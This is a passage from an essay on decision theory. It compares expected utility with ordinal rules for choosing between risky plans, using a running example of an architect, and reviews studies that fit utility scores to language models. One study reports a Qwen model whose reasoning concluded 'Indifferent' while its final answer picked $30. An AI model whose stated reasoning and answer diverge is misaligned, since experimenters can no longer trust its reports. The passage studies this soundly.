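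In Tetlock and colleagues' first experiment, student political activists judged five ordinary purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine trades that American law did not allow, such as buying votes, organs or adoption rights. On a seven-point index, outrage averaged 4.48 for the forbidden trades and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. Libertarians were hardly annoyed by either. Mainstream liberals and conservatives were more willing to volunteer against a proposal to legalise selling adoption rights if they had first read the list of forbidden trades. The researchers call this moral cleansing, and suggest that merely thinking about such a trade can make people feel contaminated.

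The second experiment gave 228 people a story about a hospital director and Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In one version, the director can save Johnny or spend the $1 million on other hospital needs. In the other, only one liver is available and a second boy needs it too. The experiment also varied what the director chose and how long he took to decide. When money was at stake, readers were more outraged if he hesitated, even if he did the right thing. Outrage averaged 1.51 if he saved Johnny quickly and 3.43 if he did so after long thought. When the choice was between two children, long thought reduced outrage from 4.37 to 3.18.

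These participants judged other people's trades rather than making their own, and the trades had no stated probabilities. The results are therefore better evidence of which comparisons people condemn than of which preferences they lack. Tetlock and colleagues add that people's actual choices may contradict a community's declaration that some value is infinite. In a later article, *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade once someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic conflict between two sacred values. If people stop refusing a trade when it is described differently, their earlier refusal is weak evidence that they had no preference, although the new description may have helped to create one.

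An architect may refuse to say how much risk of leaving a church an unfinished shell he would accept for a chance to build his full design. He might be protecting his standing as an artist, since naming a figure would show that he is willing to trade away his vision. If so, he may start to deliberate once the client points out that a compromise would give a congregation somewhere to worship. But he could also have tried to answer and been unable to, and the refusal alone doesn't show which reason he had.

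### Fitting a score to a language model

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many more times than they can ask a patient. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They gave the model two of these at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they repeated each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the model chose each one.

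They then fitted scores to these frequencies. In their statistical model, an outcome's score varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The chance that the language model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the choices split nearly evenly, the two averages are close together. If they are lopsided, the averages are further apart.

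This scale comes from how consistently the model chooses and requires no lotteries. If a model picks the compromise over the shell 76% of the time and the ideal over the compromise 92% of the time, and every σ is 1, then the compromise lies about 1 point above the shell and the ideal about 2 points above the compromise. With the shell at 0, the bold plan has an expected score of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the safe plan scores 1. A researcher can then add a description of the bold plan to the list of options, fit its score like any other, and check whether it is close to 1.2.

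Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models' preferences over lotteries fit expected utility. Some lotteries stated the odds, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Others left the model to estimate the odds, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, which could mean any of several candidates. For both kinds, the average gap between a lottery's own score and the expected score of its outcomes shrank as models became larger and more capable. For lotteries without stated odds, the gap correlated at −0.68 with accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, and the largest had cycles in under 1% of sampled triples.

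The test could have failed, so in one respect it is more informative than von Neumann and Morgenstern's calibration, where the compromise's score matches the architect's gambles by construction. But an agent could satisfy all four of their axioms and still fail the test, because the frequencies of its choices between sure outcomes could imply a different scale than its choices between lotteries do. A small average gap is also compatible with Allais's pattern, which depends on a few particular pairs of lotteries.

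A good fit also doesn't show that the score plays any part in what the model is trying to do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scores to seven models and predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write competition entries, such as essays and translations. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund some outcome, so better work would make that outcome more likely. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the prize, which was from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Judges who could not see the prizes preferred the work done for the higher-ranked prize 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

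The models had room to improve, because a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. Their preferences could still be genuine, since a person may prefer one charity to another without writing a better essay for it. But the experiment provides no evidence that the models were pursuing the outcomes they had ranked highly.

### Testing the axioms one at a time

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on each of the four axioms. For completeness, they asked every question with the options in both orders and counted a changed answer as a violation. For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of the $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. A consistent model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back. For independence, they mixed both options with the same third lottery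 and checked whether the preference stayed the same. Models that generate reasoning before they answer satisfied the axioms more often than models that answer immediately.

The prompts for continuity and independence gave the model the goal of maximising its monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction only has to compare $20 with the gamble's average prize. The researchers had therefore supplied the cardinal score, so these tests can't show whether an agent whose goal lacks one would still have orderly preferences between lotteries. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also points out that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options. A model that switched back and forth in the $20 test would instead violate the principle that a larger chance of the better prize is better.

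The completeness and transitivity prompts did not always specify a goal. In one example, a Qwen model had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. In its reasoning, it wrote that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". But its final answer was the $30, which would look like a sensible preference to an experimenter who recorded only the answer.

Conflicting choices do not show which axiom a person has violated. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes Isaac Levi's analysis, in which someone with Allais's preferences may respect independence but lack a complete ordering. The architect whose preference changes with the licence could likewise be interpreted as violating independence or as lacking a complete ordering.

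Conflicting answers may also come from several orderings, each consistent on its own. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) compares a single utility with a mixture of orderings across seven models and four tasks. The mixture often explained the inconsistencies better. This is close to Ngo's picture of a mind as a parliament of partial models. If one part of the architect cares about structure and another about light, a single score fitted to the architect's choices may average the two and describe neither.

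### Changing the order and the setting

A prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" gives a model no way to answer that it can't compare the options. When a model has no firm choice, it often picks the same letter whichever option it labels. GPT-4o tended towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders of the options turns "always A" into an even split, and the fitted scores then predict held-out choices better. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which checked for order effects in 30 models, draws the harsher conclusion that a model whose choice flips when the options change places "is not expressing a preference".

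The disagreement affects whether the cathedral compromise has a score. It scores exactly 0.4 if the architect is indifferent between the plans, but has no score if he has no preference either way. An even split fits both descriptions, so better predictions can't settle which is right. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns more generally that forced choices between two options introduce substantial artifacts, so it gives models more answers to choose from.

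Mazeika and colleagues rephrased the questions, translated them into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions among unrelated software logs. The fitted scores stayed highly correlated across these superficial changes in the two models they checked. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead changed the task, asking five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. They compared the results with those from the bare question.

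Trhlik and colleagues found that the overall ranking of their 50 outcomes changed little between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it answered the bare question. The researchers leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user expected.

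The distances between outcomes changed much more across settings than the broad ranking did. Trhlik and colleagues set the score of "no change" to zero in every setting, so the ratio of two outcomes' scores compares their distances from "no change". For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. A shift of that size could easily reverse the architect's choice. If the compromise lies 25% of the way from the shell to the ideal in one setting, multiplying by 2.47 puts it at about 62% in another, well above the 40% at which the safe plan becomes better than the bold one.

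## Comparing lotteries with only a ranking of outcomes

If an architect's ranking of buildings is also more stable than the architect's judgments of how far apart they are in value, how many choices between lotteries can the ranking settle without a cardinal score? Much of the work on this question comes from voting theory, where a ballot usually records the order of candidates but not how much better one is than another.

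### Stochastic dominance

Suppose another builder offers the architect a 40% chance of the ideal, a 10% chance of the compromise and a 50% chance of the shell. This offer gives the same chance of the ideal as the bold plan and a higher chance of at least the compromise (50% rather than 40%). The architect can prefer it knowing only where the compromise ranks, not how good it is. In general, one lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome in the ranking, it gives at least as high a chance of getting that outcome or a better one.

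This condition holds exactly when every score that fits the ranking gives the first lottery at least as high an expected utility as the second. To prove it, number the outcomes from x₁, the worst, to xₙ, the best, and write Lₖ for the chance that lottery L yields xₖ or something better. Someone who takes L is certain of at least x₁, gains the improvement from x₁ to x₂ with probability L₂, gains the next improvement with probability L₃, and so on. The expected utility of L is therefore

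EU(L) = u(x₁) + L₂[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + Lₙ[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Subtracting the same expression for M gives

EU(L) − EU(M) = (L₂ − M₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + (Lₙ − Mₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Every square bracket is positive if the score fits the ranking. If L dominates M, no round bracket is negative, so L's expected utility is at least as high as M's. If L does not dominate M, the round bracket for some outcome xₖ is negative. Some score that fits the ranking then makes the square bracket for xₖ equal to 1 and the others so small that the negative term outweighs the rest, which gives M the higher expected utility. *Random Tie-breaking with Stochastic Dominance* (Meir, 2018) uses scores of this kind to prove the result for lotteries whose outcomes are all equally likely.

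Neither of the architect's plans dominates the other. The bold plan is more likely to achieve the ideal (40% against 0%), but the safe plan is more likely to achieve at least the compromise (100% against 40%). This is why the two sets of scores in the first table rank the plans differently.

An architect who violates independence can still rely on dominance. Buchak's risk-weighted theory replaces each Lₖ in the formula with r(Lₖ). The risk function r never decreases, so a dominating lottery still ranks at least as high. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, call respect for dominance "a basic feature of any reasonable decision rule".

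The rule's drawback is that it leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked. If someone picks two lotteries over n outcomes at random, with every lottery equally likely, one dominates the other with probability 2/n, which is two in three for three outcomes and one in five for ten. Dominance will therefore help the architect choose less often as he distinguishes more kinds of building.

### Pairwise comparison

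Pairwise comparison ranks one lottery above another if the first is more likely to give the better result. Suppose the architect could carry out both plans independently. The bold plan would give the better building if it produced the ideal, which has a 40% chance, and the safe plan would give the better building otherwise. The safe plan therefore ranks higher, by 60% to 40%. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, describe this as minimising the chance of regret.

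Pairwise comparison ranks every pair of lotteries, although some pairs may tie. It also agrees with stochastic dominance. If L dominates M, then L does at least as well against M as a second copy of M would, and that copy would tie with M.

But the rule counts every win equally, however small. Suppose a gamble gives a 51% chance of the compromise with slightly finer windows and a 49% chance of the shell. Pairwise comparison ranks this gamble above the plain compromise because it gives a better building 51% of the time, though few architects would risk getting the shell for slightly finer windows.

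The rule can also produce cycles. Suppose nine buildings are numbered from 1 (the worst) to 9 (the best), and three lotteries each give one of three buildings with equal chances: {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. Any two lotteries have nine equally likely pairings. Against {1, 6, 8}, building 2 wins one pairing, 4 wins one and 9 wins all three, so {2, 4, 9} wins with probability 5/9. Likewise, {1, 6, 8} beats {3, 5, 7}, and {3, 5, 7} beats {2, 4, 9}, each with probability 5/9. The architect would therefore prefer the first lottery to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

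Four outcomes are enough for a cycle. Brandl and Brandt give an example that fits the architect's case if we add a fourth outcome, a cathedral that lacks only its tower, and rank it between the ideal and the compromise. A new towerless plan has a 60% chance of producing this cathedral and a 40% chance of leaving a shell.

| Plan | Ideal | Cathedral without tower | Compromise | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
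| Safe | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Bold | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Towerless | 0% | 60% | 0% | 40% |

The safe plan beats the bold plan by 60% to 40%. The bold plan beats the towerless plan by 40% to 36%. The towerless plan gives the better building only when it succeeds and the bold plan fails (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%), and in the remaining 24% of cases both leave a shell. The towerless plan beats the safe plan by 60% to 40%.

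An architect with these preferences might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the plan he started with. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, reply that this trick works only when the choices are offered separately. If the architect could also draw lots among the plans, no other option would beat a certain mixture of them. Here that mixture selects the safe plan with probability 1/11 and each of the other two with probability 5/11, which leaves him with a 45% chance of a shell. He must also stick to the result, because if the draw selects the bold plan, the safe plan beats it again.

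Brandl and Brandt's main case for pairwise comparison concerns groups. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any method of combining people's rankings into a transitive group ranking makes one person a dictator if it meets two apparently modest conditions. The group must follow a unanimous preference, and its preference between some alternatives must depend only on what its members think of those alternatives. Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity and let the group choose lotteries over the alternatives. They keep a technical symmetry condition, continuity, and the condition that mixing lotteries preserves preferences.

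They prove that if there are at least four alternatives and a wide enough variety of possible preferences, a method can satisfy Arrow's two conditions and treat everyone alike only if each person uses pairwise comparison. With five or more alternatives, exactly one method meets these requirements. It ranks lottery A above lottery B when a randomly chosen member of the group is more likely to prefer an outcome drawn from A to one drawn from B than the reverse.

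Brandl and Brandt's theorem is relevant to Ngo's parliament of partial models. When the votes of structure, light and ornament on three designs form a cycle, as in the earlier example, their method chooses a lottery that gives each design a one-third chance. But the theorem gives no reason for one architect with one settled ranking to compare lotteries this way, because it shows only that Arrow's conditions rule out strength of preference, and an architect deciding alone has no need to impose those conditions. Brandl and Brandt cite 2018 experiments by Butler and Pogrebna as evidence that people use pairwise comparison.

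### Quantile rules

Charles Manski proposed in 1988 that an agent could judge each lottery by a single outcome, its representative. The agent has a parameter h, which is at least 0 and less than 1, and the representative is the best outcome for which the lottery has at least a 1 − h chance of giving that outcome or a better one. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (Caragiannis, Frank and Roy, 2025) uses this definition and compares lotteries by their representatives.

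The safe plan's representative is always the compromise. On the bold plan's line, the shell covers 0 to 0.6 and the ideal covers the rest, so the safe plan ranks higher if h is below 0.6 and the bold plan ranks higher otherwise. An architect with h = 0.6 judges each plan by the best building he has at least a 40% chance of matching or beating, which under the bold plan is the ideal.

At h = 0, the agent considers only the worst possible outcome. Manski and Mullahy report Manski's result that a higher h means a greater willingness to take risks. As h approaches 1, the agent considers less and less likely successes, but it still doesn't maximise the chance of the ideal. For example, an architect with h = 0.6 is indifferent between a 40% chance of the ideal and a 90% chance.

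Caragiannis and colleagues prove that one lottery stochastically dominates another exactly when its representative is at least as good at every value of h. This is because a representative is xₖ or better exactly when Lₖ is at least 1 − h. If L dominates M, L's representative reaches every level that M's does. If Lₖ is smaller than Mₖ at some level, then at h = 1 − Mₖ, M's representative reaches xₖ and L's does not. So one lottery dominates another exactly when all quantile rules agree that it is at least as good, which is also when all scores that fit the ranking agree.

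Comparing plans at a single quantile ignores most of what the architect knows about them. At h = 0.5, the representative of the bold plan is the shell, so he is indifferent between the bold plan and a certain shell, even though the bold plan strictly dominates the certain shell. Expected utility would never treat the two as equal. Manski suggested using a list of quantiles, with each later one breaking ties left by those before it. The architect could compare plans at 0.5 and then, if they tie, at 0.6, but he would have to choose several parameters and their order.

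At h = 0.6, the bold plan beats the safe plan at a 40% chance of the ideal and loses to it at 39%, however close the compromise comes to the ideal. No probability of getting the ideal rather than the shell makes the bold plan exactly as good as the compromise, which violates continuity. Independence also fails. When both plans depend on a licence that has a 25% chance of being granted, the shell represents both plans at h = 0.6, so the architect no longer prefers the bold one.

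Despite these costs, quantile rules have a strong argument in their favor. Suppose a rule matches every lottery with an equally good sure outcome, using only the ranking of outcomes. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, shows that if the rule also respects stochastic dominance and satisfies a weak continuity condition, it must be a quantile rule.

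The bold plan, which gives the ideal with probability 0.4 and the shell with probability 0.6, shows why. Suppose the shell is at 0, the ideal is at 1, the other buildings are in between, and the rule matches the bold plan with a building at 0.3. Stretching the middle of the scale can move this building to 0.6 while the shell and the ideal stay where they are. The order of the buildings and the numbers in the bold plan have not changed, so the rule must still return 0.3, but a worse building now has that number. The rule can avoid this contradiction only by matching the bold plan with the shell or the ideal. As the chance of the ideal rises, dominance allows the match to switch at most once, from the shell to the ideal, and the point where it switches sets the parameter.

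Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, reach the same conclusion from one slightly stronger condition. The matches must still hold after changes of scale that merge neighbouring levels, as well as after those that stretch the scale, and respect for dominance then follows. These theorems do not apply to pairwise comparison, because it does not match every lottery with a sure outcome. Under pairwise comparison, the bold plan beats a guaranteed shell but loses to every better building, so no building is exactly as good as the plan.

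The theorems do not determine h. Fadina and colleagues show that, for lotteries whose possible results form an unbroken range, only the median also treats the scale symmetrically when it is reversed. An architect who wanted that symmetry would set h = 0.5 and choose the safe plan, but one who fears a ruin more than he wants a masterpiece has no reason to want it.

Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, treats the parameter as part of the agent's preferences, a measure of the agent's tolerance for bad results. To find it, someone could ask the architect what chance of the ideal would persuade him to give up the compromise, which is almost the same question as in the standard gamble. If he names 40%, then h is 0.6, and by answering he has again chosen between the plans.

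A quantile rule needs only one answer to fix its parameter for every building, whereas a cardinal score needs a separate answer for each building between the best and the worst. This also makes the rule easy to test. Under the rule, an architect who would give up the compromise for a 40% chance of the ideal must also give up the cathedral that lacks only its tower for the same chance. If he wants better odds before he risks the better building, he is not following a quantile rule. Rostek advises against these rules where the spread of outcomes is a concern, as it probably is for anyone who might be left with only the shell of a building.

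### Scores from rank positions

One can also turn positions in the ranking into scores. With three outcomes, the shell scores 0, the compromise 0.5 and the ideal 1. The safe plan then averages 0.5 and the bold plan 0.4.

This method comes from the Borda rule in voting, which gives candidates points based on their place on each ballot. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, adapts it to people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Some theories may be merely ordinal, meaning they rank a person's options without implying how much better one is than another. MacAskill thinks Kant's ethics may be an example. Kant ranks murder below lying and lying below failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill doubts it makes sense to compare the sizes of the two gaps.

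In one of MacAskill's cases, a judge named Julia is very confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She can convict, call a retrial or acquit. She gives 35% credence to a theory that ranks the options in that order, 34% to one that ranks them retrial, acquittal, conviction, and 31% to one that ranks them acquittal, retrial, conviction. If she followed the most probable theory, she would convict. MacAskill instead scores each option under each theory as the number of options below it minus the number above it, then averages the scores, weighted by her credences. The retrial gets 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60. This seems sensible, since every theory ranks the retrial first or second.

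MacAskill's probabilities apply to theories that rank the options. The architect has one ranking, and his probabilities apply to the outcomes. The arithmetic carries over, but so does a serious problem. Suppose the architect now lists three more buildings, all better than the compromise and worse than the ideal, none of which can result from either plan:

| Outcomes on the list | Score of the compromise | Safe plan | Bold plan | Higher |
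|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Safe |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Bold |

The preference flips although he has not changed his mind about anything, and one extra building would have been enough to flip it. If he then lists two ugly churches between the shell and the compromise, the compromise rises to 3/7, or about 0.43, and the safe plan is ahead again.

The architect could instead list only the outcomes that the two lotteries being compared can produce. Brandl and Brandt discuss a similar choice in voting, between a "broad" Borda rule that scores every conceivable alternative and a "narrow" one that scores only those available. For the architect, the narrow version brings back the cycle from pairwise comparison. The safe plan beats the bold plan by 0.5 to 0.4, the bold plan beats the towerless plan by 0.4 to 0.3, and the towerless plan beats the safe plan by 0.6 to 0.5. Using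 one fixed list of four outcomes removes the cycle, but makes the scores depend on buildings that neither plan being compared could produce.

MacAskill accepts that removing an unchosen option can change which option is best. In his view, moral theories have competing claims, and the strength of a claim can depend on which other options are available. This defence does not help the architect much, because it is hard to see what claim a building could have if neither plan could produce it.

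MacAskill is more concerned that the result depends on how finely someone divides the options. In his version of the trolley problem, flicking a switch ranks first, but doing nothing ranks first if flicking the switch left and flicking it right count as two options. He therefore gives each option a size, or measure, and scores it by the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. When one option is split into two, they share its size, so the result stays the same.

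If each building were assigned a size, the architect's list would no longer matter. If the ideal and the shell take up almost no space, the compromise's score on a scale from 0 to 1 is the share of the space ranked below it. But the sizes then serve as a cardinal score. MacAskill leaves the choice of measure open and relies on an intuitive sense of how large an option is. One measure he mentions counts the possible positions and velocities of all particles. By that measure the compromise would score close to 1, because nearly every way of arranging the stones is worse than a decent church. An architect who cares about his ideal has no obvious reason to let this fact about stones decide between the plans.

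*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* objects that scoring by rank gives merely ordinal theories "unjustified commitments" about how far apart their options are. The paper also questions whether anybody should believe a merely ordinal theory. Given a choice between giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999 and bombing a school, such a theory ranks the options correctly but can't imply that the bombing is much worse than the smaller gift, which the paper calls absurd. It adds that if a theory were merely ordinal, most suitable decision rules would forbid only dominated options.

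The same doubt applies to the architect. He surely knows that a missing tower is a smaller loss than a missing nave and choir. If so, his goal contains more than a ranking, though perhaps not enough to assign a number to every building.

### Voting and school places

A ranking is enough to compare two lotteries when one dominates the other. Any rule that ranks the bold plan against the safe plan has to add an assumption, such as a value of h or equal spacing between the levels. The choice of assumption can have large consequences in voting, where a method may take voters' rankings and return a lottery over the candidates.

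Such a method is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting a ranking. Whether a voter gains depends on how that voter compares lotteries, which the ballot doesn't record. As Caragiannis and colleagues explain, Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that if voters use stochastic dominance, a strategy-proof and efficient method must be a dictatorship, though the dictator may be picked at random. Caragiannis and colleagues construct methods for three candidates that avoid dictatorship when voters use quantile rules with fairly high parameters. With low parameters, only ordinary dictatorships qualify. If voters use pairwise comparison, Brandt and colleagues show that no method for four or more candidates can be efficient and strategy-proof while treating all voters and all candidates alike, though such methods exist for up to three.

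The same difficulty arises when authorities allocate school places by lottery. In *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*, Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2026) study planners who ask people only to rank the objects. Planners may do this because people can find it hard to express preferences over lotteries, or may have an incentive to misstate them. But the planner then can't distinguish between people who rank the objects in the same order but differ in how strongly they prefer one to another.

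For example, suppose three pupils all rank school A first, B second and C third, and each gets a one-third chance of each school. The first pupil's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the second's are 1, 0.1 and 0, so their expected utilities are about 0.63 and 0.37. If the first pupil instead gets a 1/6 chance of A, a 2/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C, and the second gets a 1/2 chance of A and a 1/2 chance of C, their expected utilities rise to about 0.77 and 0.50. The third pupil's chances stay the same. A planner who sees only the rankings cannot tell that this exchange would help the first two pupils.

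Heo and colleagues therefore call an allocation unambiguously efficient only if no change could help someone without hurting someone else, whatever preferences over lotteries lie behind the rankings. They find that this standard is hardly compatible with giving the same lottery to everyone who submits the same ranking. When the planner has only rankings, the worst-case welfare loss from requiring this equal treatment rises to the maximum possible as the number of people grows.

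A planner with thousands of applicants may have to accept that loss. The architect has only his own preferences to consult and no reason to misreport them to himself, so he has little reason to ignore even a rough sense of how far the compromise falls short of the ideal.

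## Goals for which only full success counts

An architect might think that a cathedral either matches the design or fails, and that failure has no degrees, rough or exact. He would then rank the compromise equal to the shell, so his ranking would have two levels instead of three.

Expected utility handles this goal easily. If the ideal scores 1 and every failure scores 0, a lottery that gives the ideal with probability p has an expected utility of

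p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so maximising expected utility just means maximising the chance of success. The bold plan scores 0.4 and the safe plan scores 0.

These preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Chances are numbers, so the architect can compare any two lotteries, and the architect's preferences never form a cycle. Continuity requires that some mixture of the best and worst of three lotteries be as good as the middle one. If the lotteries give the ideal with chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, an even mixture of the first and last is as good as the second. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the gap between their chances but can't reverse their order.

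When only full success counts, it doesn't matter which numbers are assigned to success and failure, because any two numbers in the right order are 1 and 0 on a different scale. Most of the rules that use only a ranking of outcomes also agree. Stochastic dominance ranks every pair of lotteries by their chance of success, and pairwise comparison and scores from rank positions give the same order. Quantile rules are the exception, since comparisons of h-quantiles depend only on whether each lottery's chance of success reaches 1 − h.

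### What yes-or-no goals leave out

Many early AI systems had goals of this kind. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) describes the standard approach to planning, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a state meeting some condition, called the goal. The goal divides all states into those that meet the condition and those that don't. It gives the program no reason to prefer one successful plan to another, and no guidance when no plan is sure to succeed.

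Uncertain plans can be compared by their chance of success. Wellman and Doyle credit I. J. Good with this idea for chess, where a program has to judge positions long before the game ends and can score each one by the probability of winning from it. Likewise, a half-built cathedral with a 70% chance of becoming the ideal could score 0.7, even though every finished building scores 1 or 0. Wellman and Doyle add that winning isn't the only thing that matters in chess, because games can end in draws and a match may consist of several games.

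The main example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it gets them may differ in how long that takes, how good the bananas are, whether the monkey slips on a peel, and whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse for the monkey than many without. A monkey that considered only whether it got bananas would often choose badly, but anyone who assumed the goal captured all its preferences would find nothing wrong with its choices.

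Scores of 1 and 0 also fail for the architect of the running example, because he prefers the compromise to the shell. Under those scores he would be indifferent between the bold plan and a plan with the same 40% chance of the ideal and a 60% chance of the compromise. He may still talk as if only success counted. Wellman and Doyle point out that a goal in a planning system expresses a commitment as well as a desire. If the architect calls every lesser building a failure, he may mean that he refuses to aim for one, even though he still prefers the compromise to the shell.

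Wellman and Doyle propose a weaker definition, on which a goal is a condition that the agent prefers to its opposite, other things being equal. If γ is the condition and r describes everything else about an outcome, then γ is a goal when

(γ, r) ≿ (not γ, r) for every r

provided that both outcomes are possible. A tower is a goal for the architect if, with the rest of the building held fixed, he never prefers to be without it. This does not commit him to preferring a cathedral with a tower and a leaking roof to one with no tower and a sound roof. It also settles very few choices. Goals alone put one outcome above another only if the first meets every goal that the second meets and the two are otherwise the same. The compromise and the shell probably differ in many ways that no list of goals covers, and so do the two plans.

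Planning programs often break a large goal into smaller ones, but Wellman and Doyle prove that part of a goal need not itself be a goal. If "tower and buttresses" is a goal, "tower" may not be, because a tower without buttresses may be worse than no tower. This matters a great deal for a goal set by an ideal, whose parts may have value only together. Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals are inadequate as the sole basis for rational action but still useful as shortcuts, since they narrow a program's search and give it a simple test for when to stop.

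### A ranking of failures as a tie-breaker

The architect can put the ideal first and still care how he fails. He compares two plans by their chance of achieving the ideal and considers the failures only if those chances are equal. Each outcome then needs two scores: (1, 0) for the ideal, (0, 1) for the compromise and (0, 0) for the shell. For each plan, he averages the first and second scores separately, weighted by probability. He ranks the plans by the first average and uses the second to break ties. Philosophers and economists call this order lexicographic, or lexical, because words in a dictionary are ordered the same way.

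| Lottery | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | 0.4 | 0 |
| Safe plan | 0 | 1 |
| 40% ideal, 60% compromise | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| One-in-a-million chance of the ideal, otherwise the shell | 0.000001 | 0 |

The bold plan still beats the safe plan. It now loses to the plan in the third row, as it should.

These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but they violate continuity. The compromise ranks between the ideal and the shell, so continuity requires that some gamble between those two be as good as the compromise. A gamble with a chance p of the ideal has the list (p, 0). It beats the compromise, whose list is (0, 1), whenever p is above 0, and when p is 0 it is just the shell, which is worse. So no value of p produces a tie. Nor can a single number score the compromise on a scale from 0 for the shell to 1 for the ideal, since that number would have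 to be greater than 0 and smaller than every positive p.

In his 1954 chapter *Multidimensional Utilities*, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that ordered lists can represent preferences that satisfy the other axioms but not continuity. The second entry may still need a cardinal score. Suppose the failures include the cathedral that lacks only its tower, and the architect has to choose between two plans with equal chances of the ideal. If the ideal isn't achieved, the first plan gives the compromise, while the second gives a gamble between the towerless cathedral and the shell. His ranking doesn't determine which plan he should choose, just as it didn't determine the original choice.

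He could avoid the problem by comparing the chances of the ideal, then of the towerless cathedral, then of the compromise, moving down a level only to break a tie. This rule compares every pair of lotteries and needs only the ranking, not a parameter like the h in quantile rules. But it assumes that each level matters infinitely more than everything below it. The ranking also doesn't determine whether to start at the top or the bottom, and an equally simple rule that starts by minimising the chance of the shell chooses the safe plan.

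### The price of a slight chance

The gamble in the last row of the table ranks above the safe plan because 0.000001 is greater than 0. An architect with these preferences would give up a guaranteed church for a one-in-a-million chance of the ideal cathedral. If a million architects did the same, they should expect about one ideal cathedral and 999,999 shells.

The tie-breaker would also rarely apply, because two real plans almost never have exactly the same chance of producing the ideal. The architect would usually choose on that chance alone, even if it differed only in the sixth decimal place, without considering the compromise.

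In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) raises this objection against philosophers who give some things absolute priority over others. One of his targets is Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing Mozart's music. Huemer imagines a donor who can either help very poor people or fund an art school that might produce a masterpiece. With enough training, almost anyone has a tiny chance of producing one, and the donor could pay reluctant students to try. If any chance of a masterpiece takes priority over helping the poor, all charitable money should go to art.

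People who say they have such priorities may not act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends continuity by pointing out that many people would deny that $10 could be worth any risk of death, but would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Similarly, an architect who says that nothing could compensate for a lower chance of the ideal will still take Sundays off. This is good evidence that he doesn't have the preferences he describes, but weaker evidence that such preferences would be irrational, since he may not have considered that taking Sundays off lowers that chance.

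The architect could ignore small chances of the ideal, say those below 30%. Suppose a diocese offers him two sites, and on each he can either be sure of building a compromise or take a 20% chance of the ideal, with the two outcomes independent. If he considers each site separately, he should build the compromise on both. But attempting the ideal on both gives him a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance of at least one ideal cathedral, so if he considers the sites together, he should do that instead. Huemer constructs the same conflict with a donor and two struggling artists, each of whom has slightly less than the threshold chance of producing a masterpiece.

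Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues more generally that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities creates serious problems for rational decision-making, the first being that the results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, the bold plan's 40% chance consists of many small chances, one for each day on which the builders might finish. An architect who listed the days separately could end up ignoring all of them.

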